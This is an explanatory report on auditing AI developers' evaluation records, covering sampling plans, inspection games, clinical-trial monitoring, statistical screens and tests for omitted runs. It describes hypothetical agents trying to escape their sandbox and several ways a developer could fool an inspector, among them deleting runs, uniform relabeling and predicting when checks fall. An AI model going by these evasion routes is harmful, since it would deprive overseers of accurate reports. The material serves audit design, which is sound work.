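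Tightening is therefore easier to justify than relaxing. Tightening without good reason wastes some reading time, but skipping a release might mean missing the one in which the grader stopped working. Reduced inspection could still make sense for minor updates that keep the same graders and tests. For a major new model, the inspector can use plans designed for lots that arrive singly or in short series, where switching rules do not apply. iTeh's *ISO/TC 69/SC 5/WG 2*, a catalogue of the relevant standards, lists such a system indexed by limiting quality, the error rate the buyer wants to keep out.

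### What counts as a lot

A factory lot is usually a delivery, but evaluation records have no such natural boundary. The inspector could define a lot as a reporting period, a model version or an evaluation suite (one set of tests with its grader).

A reporting period is the worst choice of lot. Suppose ten releases of equal size go into one annual lot, and 1% of the refusals are wrong in one release and none in the others. The lot has an error rate of 0.1%, so it passes the c = 0 plan 74% of the time, and the public has been using the faulty release for months before anyone decides whether to accept the lot. An evaluation suite pooled over several versions has the same weakness, although it keeps the grader constant.

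Treating each model version as a lot matches the decision people care about, but it mixes records from very different tests. In the hypothetical submission, agent runs make up 5% of the transcripts, so a sample of 300 from the whole submission would include about 15 of them. The best lot is all the transcripts behind one summary claim about one model version. For the switching rules, the inspector can keep a separate history for each evaluation suite, because the grader carries over from one model version to the next.

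The developer should not be free to enlarge the lot. If 1,000 of 100,000 recorded refusals are wrong, the lot has a 1% error rate and will probably fail. The developer could then add 900,000 tests so easy that the grader makes no mistakes on them, which would lower the rate to 0.1% without correcting any of the 1,000 errors. The inspector and the developer therefore need to agree on which tests belong to the lot before the developer runs them.

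### Deming's objection

The statistician W. Edwards Deming came to regard acceptance sampling as a waste of money. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), according to Baudin, he complained that it guaranteed that some customers would get defective products. He proposed that a buyer inspect either everything or nothing, whichever is cheaper. Inspecting everything is cheaper when the share of defective items is greater than the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting one defective item through.

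The objection rests mainly on a statistical point: when a process is stable, an inspector learns nothing about the rest of a lot from a sample. Suppose a grader mislabels each refusal independently with a known probability of 0.1%. A sample of 300 from one lot might contain no errors and a sample from another might contain two, but the inspector should expect about 1,890 errors among the unread refusals in each lot. If the inspector accepted the first lot and rejected the second, the difference would be due to chance.

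Baudin gives an example that supports Deming. A supplier has delivered a million parts, three of them defective, and now delivers 1,000 more. Without inspection, the chance that the new lot has no defects is 99.6%. Inspecting 260 of the parts raises it to only 99.7%, which is hardly worth the labour.

An outside inspector, by contrast, has no established error rate for the developer. If reading a transcript costs $5 and missing a wrong one costs $1,000, Deming's ratio is 0.5%. The inspector should read none of the refusals if fewer than 0.5% are wrong, and otherwise read all 1,890,500 of them for about $9.5 million. To choose between these options without reading everything, the inspector has to estimate the error rate from a sample.

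A second reply comes from Deming's own paper, *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), which distinguishes two kinds of study. Enumerative studies estimate how many items in a fixed list belong to some class, while analytic studies guide action on a process to improve its future output. Working out a fair price for an inventory is enumerative, and choosing between varieties of wheat is analytic. Checking how many of 1,900,000 tests ended in compliance is enumerative, so a random sample is the right tool. Deciding how closely to inspect the next release is analytic, and Deming's caution applies in full because a sample from this release includes nothing from the next one.

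He had also once taken a milder view. His list of uses for statistics in *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (1969) includes acceptance sampling, "where appropriate", to guarantee an average level of quality. If the developer corrects every error in the lots that fail, then under the c = 0 plan with 300 readings the average error rate in published records cannot exceed about 0.12% in the long run. The average is highest when the developer's original error rate is 0.33%. At lower rates there are fewer errors to publish, and at higher rates so many lots fail that the developer ends up correcting most of them. This limit holds only if the developer really does regrade every record in the failed lots, and a low average over many lots can still include a bad lot that concerns a dangerous model.

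Deming was right that rejecting a batch doesn't repair anything. If a grader keeps mislabeling half-answers as refusals, someone at the developer has to fix it.

### Submitting the same lot again

Resubmission is a more serious threat than a developer hiding errors in particular parts of the records. A developer might have a reason to hide errors this way, unlike the factory in Deming's argument. But it gains nothing by doing so if the inspector draws a simple random sample, because the operating characteristic curve depends on the number of errors, not on where they are or who put them there.

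Suppose 1% of the refusals are wrong and the developer may submit the same lot, unchanged, until it passes, with the inspector drawing a fresh sample of 300 each time. Under the c = 0 plan, the chance of passing rises from 5% on one attempt to about 40% over ten. Under the c = 1 plan, it rises from 20% to 89%. Correcting the errors that the inspector found would barely change these chances, since an average sample contains three of the 18,900 errors.

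Allowing one retry is reasonable. It raises a careful developer's chance of passing the c = 0 plan from 74% to 93%, while a bad lot's chance rises only from 5% to 10%. Allowing more retries would require a larger sample for each attempt. To keep the total risk of accepting a bad lot at 5% over ten attempts, each sample would have to contain about 525 refusals with no errors, and a careful developer would then pass any single attempt only 59% of the time. If the retry fails, the inspector should instead refuse the lot until the developer shows what caused the errors and regrades all the transcripts that the same cause could have affected. The inspector should also compare each new lot with earlier ones, because a developer could rename a model version and present its old records as new.

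### Penalties and detection power

Whether a developer tries such things depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Game theorists have studied this kind of situation since the early 1960s, when the American government commissioned work on arms control inspections. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, treat inspection as an extension of ordinary statistical testing in which the inspected party chooses its behaviour with the test in mind.

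Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version with three outcomes. The amounts here are invented, in millions of dollars:

| Outcome | Developer's payoff | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports honestly | 0 | 0 |
| It misreports and the inspector detects it | −40 | −5 |
| It misreports and the inspector misses it | +10 | −20 |

The inspector loses something even when an inspection detects misreporting, because the aim is to prevent it. Suppose a developer that misreports gains 10 if it is not caught and loses 40 if it is. If the inspector's detection power is P, the developer's expected gain from misreporting is 10 × (1 − P) − 40 × P, or 10 − 50P. This is negative when P is above 20%, so the developer then does better by reporting honestly. In general, with a gain of d and a penalty of b, the inspector needs a detection power above d/(b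 + d).

A heavier penalty can therefore make up for a weaker sample, but only to some extent. For claim B, 300 readings have a 26% chance of including at least one of 100 hidden escape attempts, so the penalty has to be about three times the gain. If the developer is hiding only ten attempts, the chance falls to 3% and the penalty has to be about 33 times the gain. A court may well refuse to impose a penalty that large for ten bad records in 100,000.

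A developer that misreports repeatedly is more likely to be caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 controls and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. Similarly, a developer that hid ten escape attempts in one release would face a 3% chance of detection, rising to 32% if it did the same in each of 13 releases.

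All these figures assume that the selection is random. If the developer can predict the selection, P falls to zero and no penalty deters misreporting. Avenhaus describes a mild case from Munich's public transport. In theory, the operator should check passengers with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, so that dodging costs as much on average as paying. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that probability is 5%. But the checks were not purely random, and habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

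The three-outcome game also assumes that an honest developer never fails an inspection, but the c = 0 plan fails a careful developer 26% of the time. Avenhaus shows that, with such false alarms, the game's result no longer holds when each side acts without knowing what the other will do. If the developer were certain to be honest, the inspector would gain nothing from inspecting and would stop, and the developer would then gain by misreporting. If the inspector instead announces a procedure in advance, including its false alarm rate, and commits to it, honesty can be the developer's best response.

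*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which studies audits of whether AI operators have properly removed data from their models, assumes that neither the auditor nor the operator sees the other's choice, because audits are commonly unannounced. For evaluation records, however, the inspector would do better to publish n, c and the consequences of failure, and keep only the random draw secret.

Commitment also resolves the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) explains that in the standard game, a larger penalty lowers the frequency of audits but leaves the rate of violations unchanged. When the penalty rises, the auditor can deter violations with fewer inspections, so it cuts back until violating the rules is as attractive as before. A regulator that raised fines and then cut the inspection budget could end up with the same amount of misreporting.

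The inspector must also avoid running out of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that when an inspector can commit to a random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. Suppose an inspector can carry out four inspections a year for a developer with 13 releases. If the developer knows that the fourth was in August, it can misreport safely until January. The inspector could instead draw lots separately for every release, giving each a 4 in 13 chance of inspection, and budget for the years in which more than four are drawn. A sample with 95% detection power would then give a 29% chance of detecting misreporting in any release, enough to deter the developer in the table. With 26% power, the chance would be only 8%, and the developer would gain by misreporting.

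## What clinical trials show about inspecting by risk

An inspector also has to divide reading time within a release among records from different teams, graders and dates. Sponsors of drug trials have a similar problem, because one trial can collect data from more than a hundred hospitals. Sponsors have moved towards risk-based checking, and researchers have tested this approach in controlled studies.

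### From full verification to risk-based monitoring

Each hospital or clinic in a trial, called a site, copies information from its patients' medical records into the trial's report forms. In source data verification, monitors compare the forms with the records. A monitor might find that a nurse typed a blood pressure of 105 instead of 150, or left out a hospital stay.

Drug companies typically visited every site in a major trial every four to eight weeks, according to FDA's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013), guidance from the American drug regulator. They did so partly because they believed the agency preferred frequent visits and 100% verification. Universities and government bodies visited less often, and regulators had relied on several influential trials that had no regular visits.

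The FDA argued that some errors matter much more than others. A low rate of random mistakes in patients' ages will rarely change a trial's result, but a few mistakes in the endpoint, the outcome used to judge the drug, "can profoundly affect study results". The FDA asked sponsors to identify "critical data and processes" before the trial starts. These normally include patients' consent, their eligibility, the endpoints and serious adverse events (grave medical problems during the trial). It then asked sponsors to consider how likely each kind of error is, how much harm it would do and how easily someone would notice it.

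The guidance also encouraged "greater use of centralized monitoring practices, where appropriate". In centralised monitoring, the sponsor's staff analyse the data from all the sites without visiting them.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) contains the current international standard. Under it, monitors should check any data "identified as data of higher criticality in the monitoring plan" against the source. They can check accuracy on samples, and may need to change the sample size if earlier results were poor. Centralised monitoring can "complement and reduce the extent and/or frequency of site monitoring", or the sponsor can use it alone. According to the FDA, relying entirely on centralised monitoring was appropriate only in exceptional circumstances under the original 1996 version.

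### How much full verification changes

In *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues measured the effect of verification in 1,168 completed trials by 53 sponsors. After a site first entered the data, 3.7% of it changed. Verification led to changes in 1.1% of the data in the median trial. Automatic software checks and reviews by other staff led to the rest of the changes.

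The researchers concluded that verification has a negligible effect on data quality. They worked for drug companies, which pay for the visits, and for Medidata, the software company whose database they used. They credited verification with corrections made soon after it, and could not separate critical from trivial data.

Their conclusion also depends on what the data are for. A trial usually compares two groups, and random copying errors affect both, so the errors are unlikely to favour one treatment. Claim A, the invented developer's 0.5% compliance rate, has no comparison group, so changing 1.1% of the recorded refusals to compliances would more than triple the rate.

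Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, analysed one trial's data with and without full verification. Sheetz and colleagues summarise that most discrepancies were random copying errors and that none changed the main conclusions, although they affected one secondary analysis. Full verification also missed four patients who should not have been in the trial. *Source data verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (2024) argues that checking all the data against the source never showed that the data were correct, because the people checking make mistakes and the source can be wrong too.

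Visits may be more useful for finding events that a site failed to report. In the median trial studied by Sheetz and colleagues, sites entered 7.5% of adverse events within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8% within a week. The figures for serious adverse events were 1.7% and 3.6%. Sites would have entered some of these events anyway, so the figures are rough estimates of what monitors found.

Sheetz and colleagues point out that a sponsor can easily notice a missing measurement remotely, because the trial's schedule lists the measurements to expect. Adverse events aren't scheduled, so a missing report is harder to notice. Claim A and claim B, that no agent tried to leave its sandbox, differ in the same way. Every misuse test should have a score, so a program can list the missing ones. An unrecorded escape attempt leaves no blank to find, so someone or something has to examine the whole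 run.

### Experiments on monitoring

The ADAMON study tested whether monitors could do less without letting through a greater number of serious problems. It randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to full verification or to a reduced programme (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*). In trials of intermediate risk, monitors on the reduced programme confirmed that every patient existed and had consented. They checked other key data for at least 20% of patients at sites without noticeable problems and 50% at sites with them. They also verified everything for one patient at each site to look for systematic errors.

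Full verification took 2.7 times as much time on site as the reduced programme. Independent auditors, who did not know which programme a site had followed, then examined the files of 1,618 patients at 156 sites. They found at least one major violation for 64% of patients under full verification and 59% under the reduced programme. This gap almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between trials and sites, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a benefit from full verification of more than 8.2 percentage points. The researchers had planned for violations in 5% to 10% of patients, and blamed some of the excess on trial rules that were too complicated or ambiguous.

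Monitors on the two programmes found problems in nearly the same share of the patients they checked, 62% and 64%, so a sample was enough to learn what was going wrong. It was less effective at getting individual omissions corrected. When the auditors arrived, 31% of the serious adverse events that sites had reported late or not at all were still unreported under the reduced programme, compared with 18% under full verification.

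ADAMON excluded high-risk trials, and Brosteanu and colleagues say it did not show that sponsors could safely abandon visits. It also did not measure how the violations affected the trials' conclusions.

Veeva's *Optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies* describes OPTIMON, which was designed as a randomised comparison of industry-style monitoring with monitoring matched to patients' level of risk, in an estimated 1,800 patients. The two programmes differ in several ways, so a difference in results would not show which part of a programme caused it. The monitoring substudy of START, an international HIV trial, randomly assigned sites to have an annual visit or none. All the sites had central monitoring and local quality checks, so the comparison can show what annual visits add to these, but not what central monitoring contributes.

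TEMPER tested whether central monitoring picks the right sites to visit. It took place in three cancer trials between 2013 and 2016, according to *Monitoring metrics over time*. Sponsors often set "triggers", which *Implementing monitoring triggers and matching of triggered and control sites* (Diaz-Montana, Cragg and colleagues, 2019) defines as risk and performance indicators chosen in advance. The TEMPER researchers paired sites that had set off many triggers with sites that had set off few, and monitors visited both. The plan was to match the sites by number of patients and time since opening, according to *Update on the temper study* (Stenning, Joffe and colleagues, 2013). This design can show whether sites with many triggers have more problems than similar sites with few, but not whether visiting them improves a trial's results.

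A review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered eight studies and five comparisons of monitoring strategies. It found no evidence that risk-based monitoring was worse than extensive visits, but the evidence was limited in quantity and quality.

None of these studies was designed to measure how often monitors catch deliberate fabrication. A doctor who invents a blood pressure can write the same number in the medical record and on the trial's form, so a monitor who compares the two will find no mismatch, however many patients' records they check. The small number of corrections in Sheetz's data and the similar results in ADAMON therefore provide little evidence about fraud.

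Risk ratings can also be poor predictors of where errors are. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 studies monitored under ADAMON's framework and found that a high-risk rating was associated with fewer problems during visits. The researchers suggest that closer regulation had led to better preparation. Someone inspecting AI evaluation records should similarly judge the harm an error could do separately from the chance that it has occurred. Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons deserve close reading, even if the most careful team ran them, because a mistake could be disastrous.

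### Central statistical monitoring

The FDA cites several publications suggesting that central analysis may detect fabrication more readily than site visits do. Someone inventing data can make two documents agree, but imitating the natural variation among hundreds of real patients is harder. The method, called central statistical monitoring, begins by calculating the same statistics for every site.

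For blood pressure, the statistician might compare each site's average, variance and share of missing readings. Invented readings may stay too close to a typical value, so their average looks right but their variance is too small. Monitors following the European guideline also look for an "unexpected lack of variability". The statistician can also count how often each last digit appears. A digital device should produce all ten about equally often, so a surplus of zeros and fives suggests that someone rounded or invented the readings. The statistician can check appointment dates too, since patients rarely attend every appointment exactly 14 days apart.

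The statistician then compares each site with the others and calculates a p-value for each statistic, the probability of a difference at least that large if the site resembled the rest. With 200 tests per site and a 5% threshold, an honest site would fail ten on average, so no single failure means much. One way to combine the tests is to average their logarithms:

score = −(1/k) × Σ log₁₀(pᵢ)

Here k is the number of tests and pᵢ is the p-value of test i. If a site resembles the others, the score should be about 0.43. A site with many slightly odd results can reach a high score even if none is striking on its own.

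The test results are correlated, because a patient with a high first reading will probably have a high second one. Sites also differ for legitimate reasons, such as an older population. The statistician should therefore judge each site's score against the actual spread of scores across sites, instead of assuming that the tests are independent and the sites identical. The sponsor then sends monitors to the sites with the most unusual scores.

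Even a good screen produces many false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose a trial has 200 sites, two of which fabricate data. If a screen flags 90% of fabricators and 5% of honest sites, it will flag about 12 sites, ten of them honest. It also has a 19% chance of missing at least one fabricator. A flag is therefore a good reason to visit a site but weak evidence of fraud. Fabrication at small sites is especially easy to miss, because five invented patients may not be enough to reveal an unusual variance.

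How often a screen misses real fraud is hard to measure. The FDA acknowledged in 2013 that there were few data comparing any monitoring methods, including visits. Researchers can test a screen on trials with proven fabrication, but those cases were all caught, and they may be easier to detect than the rest. A screen that finds all of them could therefore still miss a careful fabricator.

An inspector of evaluation records can partly avoid this problem by planting faults. The inspector could copy 100 batches of transcripts, relabel some of the compliances in 20 of the copies as refusals, and have a colleague run the screen without knowing which 20 were altered. The results would give the screen's rates of missed faults and false alarms. These rates would apply only to faults like the planted ones, so the inspector should plant several kinds.

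### Risk indicators for evaluation records

Teams, evaluation suites, graders, model versions and dates can take the place of sites. A program can calculate indicators for each of these from all two million records, which takes little work compared with reading the records. The indicators below are examples, and each can have an innocent cause.

| Indicator | Possible innocent cause | Possible problem |
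|---|---|---|
| One grader records far fewer compliances than another on the same requests | It applies better criteria | It counts partial answers as refusals |
| Many retries in one suite | A server kept crashing | Staff reran failed attempts until they passed |
| Many truncated runs | The tasks take a long time | A low step limit hides what agents can do |
| Too little variation between repeats | The developer turned off the model's randomness | The developer stored copies of one run as separate runs |
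| Unusually short successful runs | The tasks are easy | Agents found the answers online |
| Missing tool results | The logging software failed | Someone deleted part of the transcript |
| Scores that changed long after the run | Staff fixed a grading bug | Staff regraded only the unfavourable results |

An inspector can compare the variation between repeats with what chance would produce. Suppose agents solved 30% of the 200 attempts at one task in claim C, and the developer ran the attempts in 20 groups of ten. If the attempts were independent, each group would contain three successes on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. A given group would contain exactly three about 27% of the time. The chance of all 20 groups containing exactly three would be less than one in a hundred billion, so an inspector who found that pattern should look for copied runs or invented scores.

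Too much variation is also informative. If agents failed all of the first 100 attempts at a task and succeeded on 60 of the next 100, the overall success rate would still be 30%. The developer might have repaired the task halfway through, or an agent might have gained access to the answer.

The inspector should choose the thresholds before seeing the records. For example, the inspector could decide to investigate any suite in which more than 3% of runs were truncated. The European Medicines Agency asks sponsors, where relevant, to set acceptable ranges in advance and to consider whether a result outside them reflects a systemic problem. A threshold that is too easy to cross would waste the inspector's time on false alarms. If the inspector calculated all seven indicators for each of the 500 tasks in claim C and used a 5% significance level, there would be about 175 false alarms even if nothing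 was wrong, compared with three or four at 0.1%.

Inspectors can use matched pairs, as in TEMPER, to check whether the flags work. For each flagged batch, the inspector can read an equal number of transcripts from an unflagged batch of similar size in the same suite. If errors are just as common in both, the inspector should stop using the indicator behind those flags to choose what to read.

The inspector also needs time to follow up what a sample reveals. *Efficient Source Data Verification Using Statistical Acceptance Sampling* (2016) simulated monitors who checked a sample from a trial and moved to full inspection if it contained too many errors. Slightly more than half the entries they checked were in the full inspections, so counting only the samples would have understated the workload. The total workload was still substantially lower than if they had checked everything.

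### An example with two graders

Suppose the developer changed graders partway through the misuse tests in claim A. The old grader marked 1,000,000 replies and recorded 8,000 compliances, or 0.8%. The new one marked 900,000 and recorded 1,500, or 0.17%. Together they give the published figure of 9,500 compliances, or 0.5%. The model and the mix of requests were the same for both graders.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the graders. If the model complied with 0.5% of requests under both, the new grader should have recorded about 4,500 compliances, and if the tests were independent, chance would rarely change that count by more than 200. But the comparison alone doesn't show which grader is wrong. If the old grader is right, the new one missed about 5,700 compliances and the true rate is about 0.8%. If the new grader is right, about 6,300 of the old one's 8,000 compliances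 were really refusals and the true rate is about 0.17%.

The inspector can distinguish these explanations by reading 20 randomly chosen compliances from the old grader. If the new grader is right, about 16 of the 20 should be false. If the old grader is right, nearly all should be genuine. If about half are false, both graders probably made mistakes. Without the new grader, the inspector could not tell from these readings that the published rate was too low.

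Suppose all 20 are genuine. The inspector next reads a sample of 600 of the new grader's refusals. If 5,700 of that grader's refusals are wrong, the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one of the errors, compared with 84% for a sample of 600 from all the refusals. Finding one would show how the new grader fails, for example by overlooking instructions that follow an apology. The developer could then search for similar replies and regrade them.

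The true rate could still be higher than 0.8%, because the old grader may have missed compliances too. Comparing graders reveals only the mistakes they do not share, so the inspector also has to read a random sample of the responses the old grader labeled as refusals.

### One developer instead of many sites

The main weakness of the comparison with clinical trials is that an AI developer's batches can all share the same mistake. A trial's sites have different staff and patients, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake or invent data in the same way. An AI developer is one organisation, so a single instruction to its graders, such as counting every reply that opens with a refusal as a refusal, can affect all 1,900,000 misuse tests. If this made every batch miss half its compliances, the true compliance rate would be 1%, twice the recorded rate, but no batch would stand out from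 the others.

To detect such a fault, the inspector needs a standard that does not come from the developer's scores, so comparing more of the developer's batches with each other would not help. The inspector could instead read randomly chosen transcripts, apply a separately built grader to the same replies, or run new tests.

A dishonest developer can also hide tampering more easily than a dishonest hospital. A hospital normally cannot see the other sites' data, so it has to guess what average and variance will look ordinary. The developer has all the records and can calculate the same indicators as the inspector before handing the records over. It could relabel the same share of compliances in every batch, which would lower the published rate without creating an outlier. Keeping some indicators secret would make tampering harder to hide in general, but would not help if the developer changed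 every batch in the same proportion.

Trials also divide responsibility among several organisations. Hospitals hold the original medical records, and the European guideline requires monitors who were not involved in the clinical work at the site. An AI developer, by contrast, may write the tests, run them, grade the replies and store the only transcripts. The sponsor of a drug trial is not neutral either, but it can at least compare reports from different hospitals.

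Every site in a trial follows the same protocol, but a developer wants a new model to behave differently from the old one, so a difference between model versions is not necessarily an error. A sudden fall in the compliance rate might mean that the new model is safer, or that the grader no longer detects when the model complies. The inspector should therefore compare graders and dates within one version where possible, and read transcripts from both versions before treating a change between them as an error.

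A submission may have no outliers because its records are good, because a fault affects every batch, or because the developer adjusted the records to look ordinary. The absence of outliers alone is therefore not enough reason to inspect a smaller random sample of the developer's records.

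## Detecting evaluation runs that were left out

If agents tried to leave their sandbox in ten runs and the developer deleted those ten, the inspector could read every remaining transcript and wrongly confirm claim B.

The PCAOB warns company auditors that they cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and must sample from a source that includes the omitted items. To look for unrecorded debts, an auditor can sample payments the company made later and check whether its accounts had included the debts those payments settled.

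### What a developer can leave out

The simplest form of selective omission is to drop individual runs. Suppose again that the tasks behind claim C test whether agents can break into computer networks. The developer made 100,000 attempts and agents solved 40,000 of them, but it wants to report a more reassuring 30%. It has to drop about 14,300 successes, which leaves about 25,700 successes in 85,700 attempts. In general, to lower a success rate from p to r, a developer has to drop successes that make up this share of all its runs:

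q = (p − r) / (1 − r)

A developer selling a coding agent would drop failed runs instead. Raising the success rate from p to r requires dropping a share 1 − p/r of all runs, so turning 30% into 40% means dropping 25,000 of 100,000 runs.

Staff can also drop runs selectively without meaning to deceive anyone. If they look for technical faults only in runs with surprising results, and discard each faulty run they find, the discarded runs will mostly be surprising ones.

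A developer can leave out a whole evaluation. Suppose it ran four sets of hacking tests, on which agents succeeded in 30%, 35%, 50% and 55% of attempts, and published only the 30% result. That figure could be correct and every transcript behind it genuine. It would mislead only readers who took it as a summary of the model's hacking ability. The inspector therefore has to ask which other tests of that ability the developer ran.

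Excluded tasks are harder to judge, because leaving out a faulty task is often right. Kirgis and colleagues excluded half of τ-Bench Airline for good reasons. Suppose a developer ran 600 tasks, with 200 attempts at each, and excluded 100 tasks as faulty. If agents solved 80% of the attempts at those 100 tasks and 30% of the attempts at the other 500, the exclusions lowered the success rate from 38% to 30%. The inspector can ask for the rule behind the exclusions and apply it to a random sample of the tasks that the developer kept. If many of the sampled tasks have the same faults, the developer probably noticed faults mainly in tasks whose results it disliked.

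A transcript can also be present but incomplete. If an agent tried to leave the sandbox at step 90 and the transcript stops at step 80, checking a list of runs will not reveal the missing steps. The inspector would have to compare the number of steps in the transcript with a separate count, such as the number of requests the model received during the run.

### Reporting the best of several versions

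The developer may also test many versions of a model and report only the best result. A clear public example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's skill from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

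For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 random contests from the site between January and March 2025. They identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was preparing to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Including the site's separate vision leaderboard raised Meta's total to 43. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 private variants then made one model public, in second place. The contests showed which models were taking part, whether or not the leaderboard ever displayed them, so they served as a reference list. They did not reveal the hidden variants' scores.

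The highest of several noisy scores is on average higher than a single score, even if all the variants are equally good. To see this on the real leaderboard, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

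LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of the paper. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argued that the two copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. If the published margins are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. This also supports part of the researchers' argument, because a provider that submits many variants and keeps the highest score benefits from that noise.

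The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena adds that the simulation mixes two effects, since a variant may score higher either through luck or because it is better. LMArena considers helping providers find their best model part of a benchmark's job.

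That is a reasonable defence of the released model's score, provided the public gets the same version that earned it, which Singh and colleagues say is not guaranteed. The other scores also remain hidden. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena didn't address this in its first reply, since the unpublished scores would help people understand how well a company builds models. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. LMArena replied that any provider could test several variants, within the site's capacity, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. If a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to label the released model's score provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes.

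Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden variants a provider would need to have tested before luck could plausibly explain its published lead. The number depends on how similar the variants are. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so 27 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models would. In the paper's illustrative scenarios, a provider with 27 variants needs the same lead as one that made between 5 and 19 independent tries. Yang and Chen also examined 394 cases on a different leaderboard in which one model ranked just above another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the provider had tested only one variant. One of the other three leads would no longer be significant if the provider had tested as few as three variants.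 Yang and Chen stress that public data do not show how many variants a provider actually tested.

An inspector with access to the developer's records may be able to count the runs that were left out. The count matters most for small evaluations. Suppose the developer tests ten versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 30%, on 100 independent attempts each. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 23% on average. With 100,000 attempts per version, it would be about 29.8%. If the developer picked a version by its score on a small test, the inspector can ask for a new run of the same test on the released model. The new score will not be biased by that selection.

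### Drawing from a reference list

In a reverse test for missing runs, the inspector obtains a reference list and uses the dates, model version and name of the evaluation to decide which entries belong to the claim's population. The inspector then draws m entries at random and looks for each one in the submission. If a share q of the runs is missing, the chance of drawing at least one missing run is

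1 − (1 − q)^m

The formula is the same as for finding errors, but the work is much lighter because the inspector only has to check that each transcript exists. The table shows the power of the test for three hypothetical omissions. In the one for claim A, the model complied in 19,000 of 1,900,000 tests, and the developer dropped enough of those 19,000 to report a compliance rate of 0.5% instead of 1%.

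| Omission | Runs dropped | Share missing | Power of 30 draws | Power of 1,000 draws | Draws needed for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim C: report 30% instead of 40% | 14,286 of 100,000 | 14.3% | 99% | Almost 100% | 20 |
| Claim A: report 0.5% instead of 1% | 9,548 of 1,900,000 | 0.5% | 14% | 99% | 595 |
| Claim B: hide 10 escape attempts | 10 of 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 9.6% | 25,887 |

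Changing claim C by ten percentage points requires so many omissions that an inspector could find one in an afternoon. The developer could disguise the shortfall by making about 116,700 attempts and keeping exactly 100,000, but the same share of runs would be missing, so the test would have the same power. Claim B is much easier to protect by omission, because deleting ten runs removes all the evidence against it.

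For claim B, the inspector should match the complete lists instead of sampling. A program can compare 100,000 identifiers on the reference list with 100,000 in the submission in seconds, and it will find all ten missing runs if they are on the reference list. Complete matching is also better for the other two claims. Sampling makes sense in a reverse test only if each match takes human effort, for example because the reference list describes events instead of giving run identifiers.

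Matching identifiers does not prove that each transcript came from the run its identifier refers to. A developer could repeat a task until the agent behaved well and file the new transcript under the old identifier. The program should also compare start times, durations, model versions and the number of requests to the model. The inspector can then examine a small sample of the matched pairs by hand.

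Complete matching will usually reveal some runs that are missing for innocent reasons. Suppose the reference list contains 102,000 agent runs and the submission contains 100,000. The developer explains that the other 2,000 crashed, but those runs could include ten escape attempts. If the developer still has their records, the inspector can sample them as a separate population. The inspector would then need to read 518 of the 2,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, compared with 26,000 when sampling from the whole set.

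If no records of the crashed runs survive, the inspector can calculate the worst case. For claim C, the true rate is between 29.4% if all 2,000 missing runs were failures and 31.4% if all were successes. Both are within the range of 28% to 32% that the inspector and the developer agreed to test. For claim A, 2,000 missing compliances would raise the rate only from 0.5% to 0.6%. Claim B has no margin for missing runs, so the inspector could at most confirm it for the runs that have records, and should state how many do not.

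### Who controls the reference list

All these calculations assume that the reference list contains the runs the developer dropped. If the developer can edit both the list and the submission, it can delete the same ten runs from each, and the two will match. Before using a list, the inspector should find out who could have changed it.

| Possible list | What it records | Who keeps it | Main weakness |
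|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler log | Each job sent to a group of machines | The developer | One job may contain thousands of runs, and staff may delete old entries |
| Cloud bill | Machine time the developer rented | The developer and the cloud company | It does not list individual runs, and there is none if the developer owns the machines |
| API log of the tested model | Each request to the model | The developer | Staff may be able to edit it or send requests by another route |
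| API log of an outside grader | Each request to grade a reply | The company that runs the grader | It exists only if the developer used another company's model, and that company may delete it soon |
| Storage log | Files created, changed and deleted | Whoever administers the storage | The administrator may be able to switch logging off |
| Published task list | Tasks in a public benchmark | The benchmark's creators | It does not show how often the developer attempted each task |

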